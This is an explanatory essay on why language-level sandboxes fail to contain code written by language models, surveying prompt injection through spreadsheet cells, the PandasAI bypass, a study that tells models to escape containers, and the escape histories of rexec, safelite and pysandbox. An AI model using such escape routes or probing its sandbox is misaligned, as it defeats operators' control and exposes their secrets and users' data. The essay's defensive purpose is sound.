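# Why language-level restrictions fail to contain model-written code

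## What it means to contain code written by a model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code. Many applications now run that code immediately, usually before anyone has read it. Because the code may do harm, developers try to run it in a sandbox, which is any arrangement that limits what running code can reach. Some sandboxes work inside the programming language by removing functions, filtering the source or wrapping objects to block access to dangerous features. Others use the operating system or a simulated computer to isolate the whole running program. Programmers devised both approaches before language models existed, to contain code from web pages, plug-ins and strangers' accounts on shared servers.

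### Why applications run such code

The simplest use of model-written code is data analysis. A model may make a mistake adding up a long column of figures, but it can write a correct line of code to do the adding. LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine*, the guide to a tool that answers plain-English questions about tables, shows the process on a table of three cities. A user asks which city has the highest population, the model returns one line of Python that finds the row with the largest figure, and the tool runs that line and gets "Tokyo". The guide warns that the tool can run arbitrary code on the machine, and it advises against production use "without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines". Larger products work on the same principle. The tool documented in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* lets a model process files, draw graphs, and rewrite a failing script until it runs.

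Model-written code is also used in agents, programs in which a model chooses one action after another towards a goal. In the older design, the model picks from a fixed set of tools and fills in a structured form for each call. In the newer one, it writes a short program that calls the tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces this idea from PAL and Program-of-Thoughts, in which models wrote Python to do arithmetic, to CodeAct, in which agents act by writing Python. CodeAct's developers tested 17 models and found success rates up to 20% higher with code than with structured or plain-text calls. *MatClaw* (2026), which describes an agent for materials science, attributes the gain to a program's ability to chain several calls, change course after seeing a result, and use error messages to repair itself.

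In workflow automation, cost is another reason to run model-written code. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from an online drive into a customer database. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which for a two-hour meeting could mean 50,000 extra tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for). A script can copy the text directly, without the model reading it. In another of the post's examples, a script shows the model only five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. The post also acknowledges that code execution needs a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

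### A spreadsheet assistant

Suppose a company runs a web application to which customers upload spreadsheets and put questions about them. The web server, itself a Python program, sends each question to a model along with the column headings and a few sample rows. A customer asks which region sold most in the third quarter, and the model returns this:

```python
totals = sheet.groupby("region")["q3_sales"].sum()
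print(totals.idxmax())
```

The server runs the two lines and displays the answer. It also holds the company's database password, the key to the company's account with the model's provider, and the spreadsheets of every other logged-in user.

Several layers of software lie between those two lines and the hardware. The interpreter is the program that executes the Python code, and it is written mostly in another language, C. It runs inside a process, which is a running program together with the memory the operating system has given it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps processes apart and controls access to the disk and the network. To open a file, a process must make a system call, a request to the kernel, and the kernel checks whether that process has permission.

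The kernel checks the process as a whole and has no record of which line of Python led to a request. So if the server runs the customer's script in its own interpreter, and nothing else intervenes, the script can open every file that the server can open. Reading the database password doesn't require a system call, because the password is already in the memory that the script shares with the server.

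The host is whatever runs the untrusted code and needs protection from it: here the web server, and the machine underneath. An escape is untrusted code obtaining access that the sandbox was meant to deny. If the script names the wrong region, that is a bug and no escape, and a sandbox does nothing about it. What the sandbox has to keep out of reach is this:

- **Files.** The script needs one spreadsheet. It has no use for the server's source code, settings or logs. Writing matters as much as reading, since other programs may later act on an altered settings file outside the sandbox; NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats a block on such writes as mandatory.
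- **The network.** With a connection, the script could send the spreadsheet to a stranger or contact the company's database. The hosted service described in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* cuts off the internet completely, so scripts must make do with the libraries already installed.
- **Secrets.** Passwords and keys may be in files, in memory, or in environment variables, the settings that a process inherits from the program that started it. NVIDIA's advice is to start the sandbox with no credentials, or very few, and add only what the task needs.
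- **Other users' data.** The leak can run through the sandbox itself. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a fresh sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users can carry material from one to the next.
- **Unlimited memory and time.** A script that never finishes can stall the server for every customer without reading anything private. Anthropic's service allows each container one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk, and stops commands that run too long.

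### Why the code counts as untrusted

Untrusted code is code that an operator must assume could do anything its environment permits, whoever or whatever wrote it. Calling code untrusted means that the operator cannot be sure what it will do, not that its author is malicious. Pigment (2026), a company whose agents run generated Python, treats all of it as an untrusted workload.

Someone can inspect ordinary software before installing it, but the spreadsheet script did not exist until the customer asked the question. A person cannot realistically read every such script either. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents on Linux, reports that a single task may involve running untrusted code dozens of times a minute. Many coding tools ask the user to approve each action, but NVIDIA warns that people get used to the prompts and approve without looking. Instructing the model to write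 only safe code does not solve the problem either. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) argues that designers should assume malicious input may have compromised the model, and should base security on components whose behaviour people can predict and audit.

Harm can arise in three ways, and they ask different things of a sandbox.

#### An honest mistake

A model may simply get the code wrong. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes a case from September 2026. An agent repairing software for analysing stock-options data had to rebuild a testing environment that contained links to folders elsewhere. The agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. It also wrecked the project's stored history.

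Code can also overuse resources without anyone intending harm. In *Running in CIRCLE?*, Chua (2025) gave seven code-running models from OpenAI and Google 1,260 requests for heavy use of processor time, memory or disk. All but 60 of the requests came with an innocent-sounding reason, such as tuning a server. Outright refusals ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, which still ran the requested job to completion 70.2% of the time. The models date from 2025, and Chua kept the requests within the limits typical of hosted interpreters, so the figures show willingness to run the code, not damage. They suggest that a model's judgement is no substitute for a memory limit. An enforced limit did stop jobs on Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which ran out of time on 65.1% of requests. Chua links that figure to Google's 30-second cutoff.

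To guard against mistakes, a sandbox has to firmly limit file access, memory and time, and the limit on file access has to cover whatever a link points to. It does not have to withstand deliberate attacks. A restriction with an obscure gap may work for years, because faulty code is unlikely to hit the gap by chance. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, an early guide to the company's agent library, reports that the library's restricted Python interpreter had been used many times without any observed damage. This is decent evidence that the interpreter protects against mistakes, but little evidence that it would stop an attack, and the guide admits that it is "not watertight".

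#### Code steered by prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a third party places in a model's input and that changes what the model does. The spreadsheet assistant is exposed to it by design. Suppose the customer's file came from a supplier, and one cell contains instructions for the model. The model receives the customer's question and the supplier's cell as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell commands from data. The script it writes may therefore serve the supplier, even though the customer is honest and the model is working as usual.

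Sometimes the attacker is the user. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) describes such a flaw in a library much like the spreadsheet assistant. Anyone with access to the chat box could get the model to write Python of their choosing, which then ran with the permissions of the process hosting the library. PandasAI blocked certain modules and had a list of permitted ones, among other restrictions, but researchers at NVIDIA bypassed them. CERT attributes the flaw to the library's implicit trust in the code its agent generated. The developers responded with stricter security settings and a separate sandbox. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* now strongly recommends the sandbox for public-facing applications and systems shared by several customers.

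So the sandbox faces a human adversary who can study it at leisure and try again after each failure, which makes even an obscure gap unacceptable. Closing the gaps is still not enough, because a steered script can do harm with access that the operator gave it on purpose. If it may read the spreadsheet and use the network, it can send the spreadsheet away without escaping the sandbox. *Sandlock* identifies the dangerous combination as private data, a way to communicate outward, and exposure to untrusted content. It proposes splitting the task so that the stage that handles untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that content.

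#### A model that works against the restriction

In the remaining case, nobody has tampered with the input, and the model itself writes code meant to get past the sandbox. This need not involve malice, because a model trying to finish a task may treat the restriction as one more obstacle.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) explains that a sandbox designer has to assume the model can already run code. In ordinary computer security, much of the defence goes into preventing intruders from running any code. An agent's operator lets the agent run code from the outset, so the only remaining question is whether it can get out. The researchers give a model a command line inside a container (a group of processes that the kernel isolates from the rest) and tell it to escape, without telling it where the weakness is. The model succeeds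 if it reads a particular file on the host. Nobody monitors the attempt, and the only limit on its length is a cap on tokens. The researchers sensibly exclude attempts to persuade a human operator to let the model out, since no sandbox for code would prevent that.

An operator can reduce the risk of prompt injection by screening files for suspicious text or refusing files from strangers, but these defences don't help when a model writes code that breaches the sandbox without any malicious input. Code-writing agents are useful because they can run a script, read the error and try a variation, and they can probe a sandbox's boundary in the same way. The sandbox therefore has to contain code from a model that may have been trained on the published literature on sandboxes and can make many attempts with little effort. Its security cannot depend on the model cooperating or lacking information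 about how the sandbox works.

An operator often cannot tell from a finished script whether it came from a mistake, a supplier's hidden instruction or the model's own plan. A line that deletes a folder looks the same in all three cases. The choice of sandbox therefore depends on the worst case the operator is prepared to take seriously.

### Where the boundary can sit

A language-level restriction is a sandbox enforced inside the interpreter or by a library, in the same process as the host application. In the spreadsheet example, the web server would run the model's two lines itself, subject to rules. It might reject any script that mentions a forbidden function, or supply an environment that contains only the spreadsheet and a few arithmetic functions. Hugging Face's interpreter, for example, permits only the imports that the developer has listed and caps the number of operations. The password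 stays in the same memory as the script, and the rules are meant to stop any expression in the script from reaching it.

Start-up time gives developers a practical reason to restrict code at the language level. *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) describes Monty, a small embeddable interpreter for part of Python. Its makers report that it starts in a few microseconds, while a full container takes hundreds of milliseconds. A script in Monty can access files or the network only through functions the developer supplies.

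With OS-level isolation, the operating system kernel enforces the sandbox from outside the process. The web server would start a second process, give it the script and a copy of the one spreadsheet, and wait for the printed answer. Inside that process, the script could use all of Python. The kernel would block its system calls for other files or the network, and would stop it if it exceeded its memory or time limit. The password would remain only in the server's memory, unless the server had passed it on in an environment variable. A virtual machine isolates the script further. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which handles the script's system calls instead of the host's kernel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a commercial service that starts a minimal virtual machine in under 200 milliseconds.

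These arrangements differ in their trusted computing base, which is all the code that must be correct for a sandbox to contain the code it runs, and in their attack surface, which is all the operations that untrusted code can use to act on that base. When the server runs the script under its own rules, the trusted computing base includes those rules, the interpreter, and every library whose objects the script can touch, including the one that supplies `groupby`. The attack surface is everything a Python expression can do with those objects. When the script runs in a separate process, the trusted computing base is mainly the kernel and the software that sets up the isolation. The attack surface is the system calls still open to the script, plus the channel that returns its answer to the server.

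A developer can put one sandbox inside another. Willison did this by compiling Monty to WebAssembly, an instruction format that browsers run in a confined space.

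## How a restriction inside the language works, and what must be true for it to hold

Developers build language-level restrictions in four ways, each with its own assumptions, and many real systems combine several.

### Four techniques

One way to restrict a script is to inspect it before running it. A crude checker searches the text for forbidden words. A better one parses the script into a syntax tree, a structured record of which expression sits inside which, and accepts only certain kinds of expression. RestrictedPython, a tool that began inside the Zope web framework, does this with a replacement for Python's compiler. Yahoo's ADsafe similarly checked advertisements, so that publishers could let them run JavaScript without giving them access to the whole page. *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure JavaScript Subsets* (Finifter, Weinberger and Barth, 2010) describes how ADsafe kept advertisements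 from using global variables and a list of dangerous property names. ADsafe also banned constructs that create new code at run time, because a checker cannot inspect that code before the script runs.

A source check works only if everything dangerous is visible in the source. But a program can compute a property's name while it runs, and *ADsafety* (Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) points out that syntax alone cannot settle whether such a name is safe. ADsafe therefore required programs to make these lookups through a library function, which checked each name when it was used.

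A host can also limit which built-in functions a script can call by name. The interpreter gives each script a table of these names, and the host can supply a shorter table that omits, say, the function for opening files. RestrictedPython comes with several such tables. Its documentation says that checking at compile time "is not sufficient as a sandbox environment", since library calls would all still work. Removing a name works only if the script has no other way to reach the function. The function stays in memory, where the rest of the program still uses it, and another object that the script can see may lead back to it.

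When a script needs a host object but should not have full use of it, the host can pass a wrapper, an intermediary that checks each use. *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (Swasey, Garg and Dreyer, 2017) gives a very small example. A programmer has a memory cell that must always hold an even number, and wants a stranger's code to be able to read it. The programmer gives that code only a function that returns the cell's current contents, so the code can read the cell but cannot write to it. The JavaScript library vm2 extends the idea to every interaction between script and host. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* (2016) describes a variant in which the script can read the real objects, but its writes go to shadow copies that exist only inside the sandbox.

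Wrapping works only if nothing crosses the boundary unwrapped in either direction, which is hard to ensure. According to Politz and colleagues, ADsafe's library had to wrap every page element it returned, wrap the arguments that the browser passes to the advertisement's functions, and never hand a real page element to an imitation object that the advertisement had supplied. The library was only 1,800 lines long but included about 50 calls to run-time assertions and 40 type tests. Checks of this kind can also be slow. Finifter and colleagues timed two versions of Caja, a system that adds a check to every property access. The version that accepted less of JavaScript slowed simple reads and writes by about 20%, and the more permissive one slowed them by 1,000% or more.

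The remaining technique is to embed a second interpreter, for a smaller language, and run the script in that. Monty, the interpreter for part of Python that Willison tried, works this way. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions WebAssembly engines as another memory-safe environment for agents' code. The small language has no function for opening files unless the developer adds one, so there is none to hide. The restriction holds only if the small interpreter is correct and the added functions are narrow. Adding a function that returns any file by name, for example, undoes the restriction. For the technique to be practical, scripts must also be able to run with only the features the small interpreter supports. The two-line spreadsheet script calls `groupby`, which comes from a large library that a small interpreter may not be able to run.

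### Containment as reachability

Each of these techniques contains a script if, and only if, the script cannot reach a forbidden object. The script starts with some objects and can get others through permitted operations, such as reading a property or calling a function that returns an object. An object is reachable if the script starts with it or can obtain it through some chain of these operations.

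Let S be the set of starting objects and F the set of forbidden ones. Let R₀ = S, and let Rₙ₊₁ be Rₙ together with everything that one permitted operation can produce from members of Rₙ. Containment means that no Rₙ shares a member with F.

Here is a case with six objects. The script starts with A and B, and F is forbidden.

```
A ──┐
    ├──→ C ──→ D   (no arrow)   E ──→ F
B ──┘
```

E is a host object that needs F for its own work. The script can reach only C and D, so the sandbox holds. If somebody adds an arrow from D to E, perhaps so that D can produce better error reports, the script can go from A to C to D to E to F. A reviewer who looked only at the new arrow would miss the danger, because the arrow connects two ordinary objects, neither of them forbidden, and the danger comes from the whole chain.

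The picture also shows what each technique changes. Removing names shrinks the starting set, but in this example that achieves nothing if the host removes B and leaves A. A source check deletes arrows by forbidding the operations they represent. A wrapper replaces E with a substitute that has no arrow to F. With a separate interpreter, the picture starts empty and the developer adds every arrow.

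The graph of references between objects changes while a program runs, because an object that holds references to two others can pass one of them to the other. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*, a paper on object capabilities (references that are also the only means of using the things they refer to), states the rule for these changes as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Two groups of objects with no link between them can never acquire one, because no object can reach both groups to pass a reference between them. An analyst who assumes that every reference that can be passed will be passed can therefore reliably show that some objects will never gain access to others, but can only say of the rest that they might.

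Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read it through Alice, though he lacks permission. Keeping F from a sandboxed script may therefore not be enough. A wrapper that never releases the database connection satisfies the diagram, but it doesn't protect the database if it runs whatever query the script sends. The list of forbidden things has to include effects as well as objects.

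### Logic escapes, memory-safety escapes and exhaustion

The object graph describes everything a script can do only if the interpreter enforces it. *Transaction-based Sandboxing for JavaScript* notes that in a memory-safe language, a function can affect only the objects reachable from its parameters and from global variables. Python and JavaScript are memory-safe by design, but their usual interpreters are written largely in C or C++, which are not. A sandbox can therefore fail because the graph includes an object the script shouldn't reach, or because a memory bug in the interpreter lets the script bypass the graph.

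A logic escape uses only operations that work as the language's designers intended, including one that the restriction's author overlooked. NVD's *CVE-2026-55830 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of known vulnerabilities, describes an example in RestrictedPython. The checker covered every kind of function argument except one, which let a script bypass the host application's access policy. The entry classifies the flaw as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

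A memory-safety escape exploits a bug in the interpreter to do something the graph has no arrow for, such as reading or overwriting another object's memory. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) describes a type confusion bug in CPython, the standard Python interpreter, in which the interpreter handles an object of one type as though it were another. The bug was present from version 3.11 until 3.13.2 and made it possible to bypass RestrictedPython's checks.

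The sandbox's maintainers can fix a logic escape themselves, usually by forbidding something more, but a memory-safety bug must be fixed in the interpreter, which somebody else may maintain. A logic escape gives the attacker whatever lies at the end of the chain, which may be one file's contents or a function that runs any command. Control over the interpreter's memory can be worse, because the attacker can then do anything the kernel allows the process to do, however carefully the sandbox wraps its objects.

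A script can crash the server by filling its memory without obtaining any forbidden object, so resource exhaustion is neither kind of escape. According to vm2's documentation, the library is meant to stop escapes and does not by itself prevent every form of exhaustion. In-process limits can fail to interrupt native code. vm2's timeout cannot interrupt a single very large memory request, because the request runs as one uninterrupted piece of C++. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) reports the same problem in pysandbox, a Python sandbox that Stinner had developed for three years. Its timeout had no effect on long calculations inside functions written in C, so Stinner removed the timeout.

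### The argument that a restriction will fail

Many programmers have concluded that sandboxes inside Python or JavaScript are hopeless. The argument has four premises:

1. General-purpose languages offer many routes from one object to another.
2. New versions of a language add routes.
3. The interpreter's own bugs lie below every check.
4. One missed route defeats the whole restriction.

These premises are not equally strong.

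#### Many routes

Python and JavaScript have many routes between objects. vm2's own maintainers warn of the "sheer number of ways to traverse from one object to another" in JavaScript. Python Security, a guide to the security of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, points to introspection features that let a program examine its own objects and functions. It adds that some conveniences run code without an explicit request, and that one way of writing a special character makes the interpreter load a module. It advises, "Don't try to build a sandbox inside CPython."

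But a large number of routes defeats the restriction only if the designer has to find them all. With a denylist the designer does, because anything not listed is permitted. An allowlist forbids everything it doesn't list, including routes the designer never thought of. Finifter and colleagues proposed replacing ADsafe's denylist of property names with an allowlist. An advertisement could then use only names that began with its own identifier or that the page had explicitly granted. This blocked access to methods the page had added for its own purposes, without anyone having to list them. They report that the restricted language remained as expressive as before. An allowlist can still fail, since a permitted feature may lead to something unexpected, as D did in the diagram, but it leaves far fewer things to check.

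#### New versions

RestrictedPython's change log is good evidence for this premise, because the maintainers were looking for this problem. Version 5.2, released in November 2021, added support for Python 3.10, and its entry says that an audit of Python's changes found nothing that needed action. But Python 3.10 had given one kind of error object a reference to the object involved in the error. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-47532* (2024) reports that scripts could indirectly obtain protected information as a result. The fix came in September 2024, nearly three years after the audit.

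The Python developers had discussed whether the new reference was safe. Pablo Galindo Salgado, posting as pablogsal (2019), concluded that it should be, since it would neither keep objects alive for longer nor create circular references. Those are sensible criteria for memory management, but they don't show whether untrusted code can follow the reference. People who maintain a general-purpose language have little reason to check that, because ordinary programs run with full access anyway.

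A source check that works by allowlist copes better with new syntax, because it rejects that syntax until someone approves it. RestrictedPython's maintainers have been this cautious even about the three dots that Python accepts as a statement. They allowed it in 2019, disallowed it four months later because the security implications were "not 100 % clear", and allowed it again in 2026. The error-object leak got through because it used a new property on an old object, which involved no new syntax. Approval can also be incomplete. Until 2026, RestrictedPython's checker overlooked a kind of argument that *PEP 570* (Hastings, Galindo Salgado and colleagues, 2018) proposed and Python adopted in version 3.8.

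Freezing the language version would not have been enough for ADsafe, because the host application can also add routes around the restriction. ADsafe's designers vouched for their denylist on an otherwise empty page, but publishers add methods to JavaScript's built-in objects, and every script on the page can then access them. Finifter and colleagues examined 90 of the 100 most popular US websites, leaving out the adult ones. Of those 90, 53 would have exposed new properties to an advertisement that ADsafe had approved, and 33 of the 90 exposed at least one that a malicious advertisement could have exploited.

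#### Bugs beneath the checks

Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of C in two directories of Python 3.4's source code, all of it part of pysandbox's trusted computing base. No check written in Python can repair a mistake in that code.

An interpreter bug matters only if permitted code can trigger it, so a restriction that forbids the triggering feature protects the host even if the bug is never fixed. In January 2025, RestrictedPython's maintainers dealt with the type confusion this way, by removing the form of error handling that triggered it. A smaller permitted language should, other things being equal, expose fewer bugs. But nobody knows in advance which features to drop, and RestrictedPython had allowed that one since November 2022.

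Using an embedded interpreter for a small language means relying on different code, which may be smaller or written in a safer language but can still have bugs. OS-level isolation likewise relies on the kernel, which can also have bugs. But if the interpreter runs in a separate process, an attacker who takes control of it gains only that process's permissions.

#### One missed route

Stinner wrote of pysandbox, "A single bug is enough to escape the whole sandbox." This is true of the reachability condition, which fails if even one chain exists. The practical consequences of a bug vary. The error-object flaw leaked information but, according to Ubuntu's description, did not let a script run commands on the host. One of the ADsafe bugs that Politz and colleagues found let an advertisement interfere with the styling code of the page and of other advertisements, which is a limited breach.

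Simple arithmetic shows how small risks accumulate. Suppose that a language has 500 features, and that each has a 0.2% chance of containing a leak that the designer missed. Suppose also that the leaks are independent, so that a leak in one feature makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that none leaks is then

0.998^500 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. To raise it to 99%, the designer would have to cut the risk per feature to about 1 in 50,000, a hundredth of the original figure.

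The numbers are invented, and the features probably don't leak independently. One misunderstanding by the designer may open several features at once, in which case the chance of having no leaks is higher than 37%. In the extreme case, where a single mistake opens either all 500 features or none, it is 99.8%. On the other hand, counting features one at a time ignores combinations. Five hundred features make 124,750 pairs, and two features that are harmless alone may leak together. The calculation shows how a designer can be right about nearly every feature and still fail to contain the code, but it doesn't estimate how often real sandboxes fail. In Finifter and colleagues' survey of real websites, all but one of the sites that exposed more than 20 new properties exposed something exploitable.

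Together, the premises make a strong case against relying on a denylist to stop an attacker in a full general-purpose language. The case is much weaker against a small language with an allowlist, which has fewer routes and lets its designer choose when to add more.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes make a shorter argument, that containment inside a language is mathematically impossible. They base it on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 about properties of what a program does, not of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

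"Never reaches a forbidden object" is a property of this kind, and no perfect checker for it can exist. For any harmless calculation, we can write a script that performs the calculation and then reaches for the forbidden object. The script breaks the rule exactly when the calculation finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether any calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

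The theorem allows for a checker that errs only by rejecting safe scripts. Such a checker is sound, meaning that every script it accepts is safe. It could reject the script in the last paragraph because the script mentions the forbidden object, without working out whether the calculation finishes. Soundness doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a checker that rejects everything is sound, but a sound checker that accepts only arithmetic on supplied numbers is occasionally useful. The theorem also doesn't rule out wrappers, which judge only the current request and don't need to predict the rest of the run.

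Miller and Shapiro complain of a similar misreading in the theory of access control. They say a well-known result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules for which nobody can calculate where access rights will spread. Readers have taken it to mean that the calculation is always impossible, but Miller and Shapiro cite at least three systems for which it is possible.

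Researchers have proved containment for some restricted languages. *The Essence of JavaScript* (Guha, Saftoiu and Krishnamurthi, 2010) defines a restricted part of JavaScript and proves that programs in it cannot reach XMLHttpRequest, the browser object for making network requests. Politz and colleagues analyzed the production code of ADsafe. Their method is to find a set of objects that includes the starting objects and excludes the forbidden ones, and then to show that no permitted operation leads out of it. This set can be larger than the set of reachable objects, so they didn't have to compute the reachable set itself. They described the larger set as a type, which is a rule about what a value may contain, and a program checked ADsafe's library against it in 20 seconds. After ADsafe's author fixed the bugs this exposed, Politz and colleagues could prove that advertisements never load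 new code and never get a direct reference to a page element.

Making a restriction sound makes the language less useful. Stinner's repairs to pysandbox eventually banned ordinary operations such as deleting an entry from a dictionary, and Stinner judged the result unusable for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)". A model can rewrite a rejected script in seconds, so false alarms may matter less with generated code than they did with human authors, provided the model can still do the job in the language that remains.

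A proof also covers only what it states. The ADsafe proof could not establish that advertisements stay within their own part of the page. After a counterexample, ADsafe's author withdrew a further claim that advertisements on the same page cannot communicate. The proof assumes that JavaScript behaves according to its rules, so it does not cover memory-safety bugs in the browser. It also assumes that the page adds nothing to JavaScript's built-in objects, but most of the websites in Finifter and colleagues' survey did add to them.

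## Python: from restricted execution to the end of pysandbox

Programmers who built sandboxes inside the standard Python interpreter had no proof like ADsafe's. Three of them instead invited other people to try to break their sandboxes.

### rexec and the Grail browser

Python's standard library once included two modules, rexec and Bastion, for running untrusted code with limited powers. rexec set up the restricted environment, and Bastion wrapped objects that the host program shared with it. According to the Python documentation's *Restricted Execution*, the interpreter enforced part of the restriction by checking which table of built-in functions a piece of code was using. If it wasn't the standard table, the code ran in restricted mode, where the interpreter blocked some kinds of introspection, such as reading a function's global variables. The host could fill the table with its own versions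 of functions under their usual names, so a script that called the ordinary function for opening files might get a substitute that didn't allow writing.

An older edition of the Python documentation gives the Grail web browser as an example of a program that needed restricted execution. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, started Grail in 1995. It could run applets, small Python programs from any website, much as browsers run JavaScript. Grail's *Restricted Execution Mode* describes the modest goal of stopping applets from changing files or starting other programs. Restricted mode could not fully prevent an applet from crashing the browser or using up memory, so the manual advised users to avoid untrusted sites and, if necessary, to kill Grail.

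Grail's last release came out in 1999, but rexec stayed in Python while the language changed. Early versions of Python kept built-in types, such as lists, separate from the classes that programmers define. Python 2.2 merged the two, which gave programs new ways to inspect and alter classes. In the mailing-list thread *known obvious thing or bug (rexec)?*, Samuele Pedroni reported that the interpreter applied its checks to old-style classes but skipped essentially all of them for the new ones. When somebody in the thread suggested that changes on this scale would be rare, Van Rossum replied, "Every change is a potential security hole."

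On 6 January 2003, van Rossum announced in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003) that rexec and Bastion would stop working in Python 2.3 and in the next release of 2.2, because the developers lacked the resources to fix them. Older versions also had known holes, though smaller ones. That evening, he wrote in *new features for 2.3?* (2003) that restricted mode would be welcome back even in imperfect form, but that it lacked people with time to think about it. By December, Hylton was less hopeful, writing in *rexec.py unuseable* (2003) that people had designed Python's newer features without considering rexec and that reconciling the two would probably take a new mechanism.

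The database PostgreSQL let users write functions in Python and relied on the old mechanism, rexec, to keep those functions away from the rest of the server. Van Rossum (2003), in *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, told PostgreSQL's developers that Python had no secure restricted mode. Tom Lane, one of the developers, concluded that they would have to reclassify the Python feature as untrusted or remove it.

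### Tav's safelite challenge

In February 2009 a programmer known as Tav proposed reviving restricted mode. Tav thought that rexec had failed because it relied on classes, and wanted to use functions instead. A Python function can use a variable that its callers cannot see, so a function for reading files could hold a real file object, which can also write, and return only text. This works only if the interpreter also blocks the introspection features that expose a function's hidden variables. Tav offered a six-line patch to close the remaining gaps, along with a demonstration called safelite.

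To win over the Python developers, Tav set a challenge, which Cannon (2009) quotes in full in *Challenge*. Safelite gave the attacker a tool for reading files, and the attacker had to find a way to write a file. Crashes and resource exhaustion did not count. The prize was dinner and drinks.

Victor Stinner won that evening, as tav (2009) conceded in *Challenge*. (Stinner later dated the challenge to 2010, but the list's archive shows 2009.) Safelite had left in a built-in function that could undo some of safelite's own removals. Tav removed that function and continued the challenge, but other people broke the new version within hours. One of them exploited the untrusted script's ability to replace built-in functions that safelite's trusted code also used. Tav concluded that trusted code should never make assumptions about the state of global variables.

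One participant felt that an attack should count only if it was hard to fix. Stinner replied in *Challenge* (2009) that "any hole is enough to break a jail." Tav took the same results as a sign that the approach was holding up, because each hole had been trivial to fix. But how easily a hole can be fixed doesn't indicate how many others remain. Tav's narrower aim was to find introspection features that the patch had missed, and the challenge did turn up several.

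Stinner, in *Python jail*, blamed Safelite's denylist. Safelite started with a complete Python and hid the parts that looked dangerous, when it should have started with an empty environment and added safe functions one at a time. Tav agreed that a real product should work that way. Greg Ewing's deeper objection was that Python objects come with a huge number of powers. A host must consider both what a script could do with each object it receives and what could happen when trusted code uses an object the script supplies. Van Rossum (2009) recalled in *Challenge* that Pedroni had cracked rexec in the second way, by getting the trusted code to call one of its own functions with arguments chosen by the untrusted code.

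### pysandbox

Stinner thought Tav's approach was promising and built pysandbox on the same ideas, with more protections. The first public challenge came in February 2010 and version 1.0 in June. He wanted to merge pysandbox into Python once it was stable.

Stinner did not expect pysandbox to be foolproof, even at the start. In *Challenge*, Stinner (2010) distinguished protecting the operating system's files and network from protecting objects inside the Python process. A foolproof sandbox for the files and network had to sit between Python and the operating system. But a sandbox there cannot give a script a read-only view of one of the host program's objects, which pysandbox was meant to do.

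The same discussion included a false alarm. Stinner examined the Python restrictions that Google had published for App Engine, its web application hosting service, and found seven vulnerabilities in an hour. Google replied that this code only imitated the real sandbox so that developers could test their programs on their own computers, and that the real sandbox worked at the level of the operating system.

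pysandbox used an allowlist for built-in functions and a denylist for the attributes of objects, as Stinner explained in *Python jails* (2011). The denylist was the weak part, and Stinner (2012), in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, acknowledged the risk. pysandbox also ran a chat-room bot on a French Python channel, where the bot's main users were people trying to break out. In the post that ended the project in November 2013, Stinner listed what they and others had found:

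| When | Flaw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Three months after version 1.0 | Scripts could alter the table of built-in functions that the sandbox relied on | Ban several ordinary dictionary operations |
| Just after that repair | Scripts could alter the same table by another route | Ban that route |
| Seven months later | A known interpreter bug let scripts crash the process, and the timeout could not stop long calculations in C | Block the attribute that triggered the crash, and remove the timeout |
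| A few weeks before the project ended | An error report could reveal the contents of any file | Block the built-in function involved |
| The same challenge, within the same day | An error's record of the call stack led to the host's variables | Block the attributes that formed the route |

Stinner lists no new break between about the middle of 2011 and the autumn of 2013, when a security challenge targeting pysandbox produced two in less than a day. Both used standard features of Python, so people must not have been looking hard for flaws in the years between.

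### How error reports expose what a sandbox hides

pysandbox ran each script in its own namespace, the set of names a piece of code can use, and hid the host's namespace from it. But the host had called the script, and Python keeps a record of every call in progress so that it knows where to return. Each entry in this record, called a frame, holds the variables of one function and a link to the frame of whatever called it. The host's variables are therefore a few links away from the script's own.

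Most languages keep such a record, but Python also makes it available to ordinary programs as objects, because debuggers and testing tools need it. When an error occurs, Python attaches the relevant frames to it, and the program can catch the error and examine them. The arrow from script to host in the reachability diagram is therefore part of how error handling works. A sandbox can block it only by finding every feature that exposes a frame, and Python's developers add such features for good reasons.

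The other 2013 flaw came from error messages rather than a hidden object. An error message displays the line of source code at fault, which the interpreter gets by opening and reading the file. The interpreter does this with the permissions of the whole process, even if the script has no function for opening files. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the script has no permission to read the file but has the authority to read it through the interpreter.

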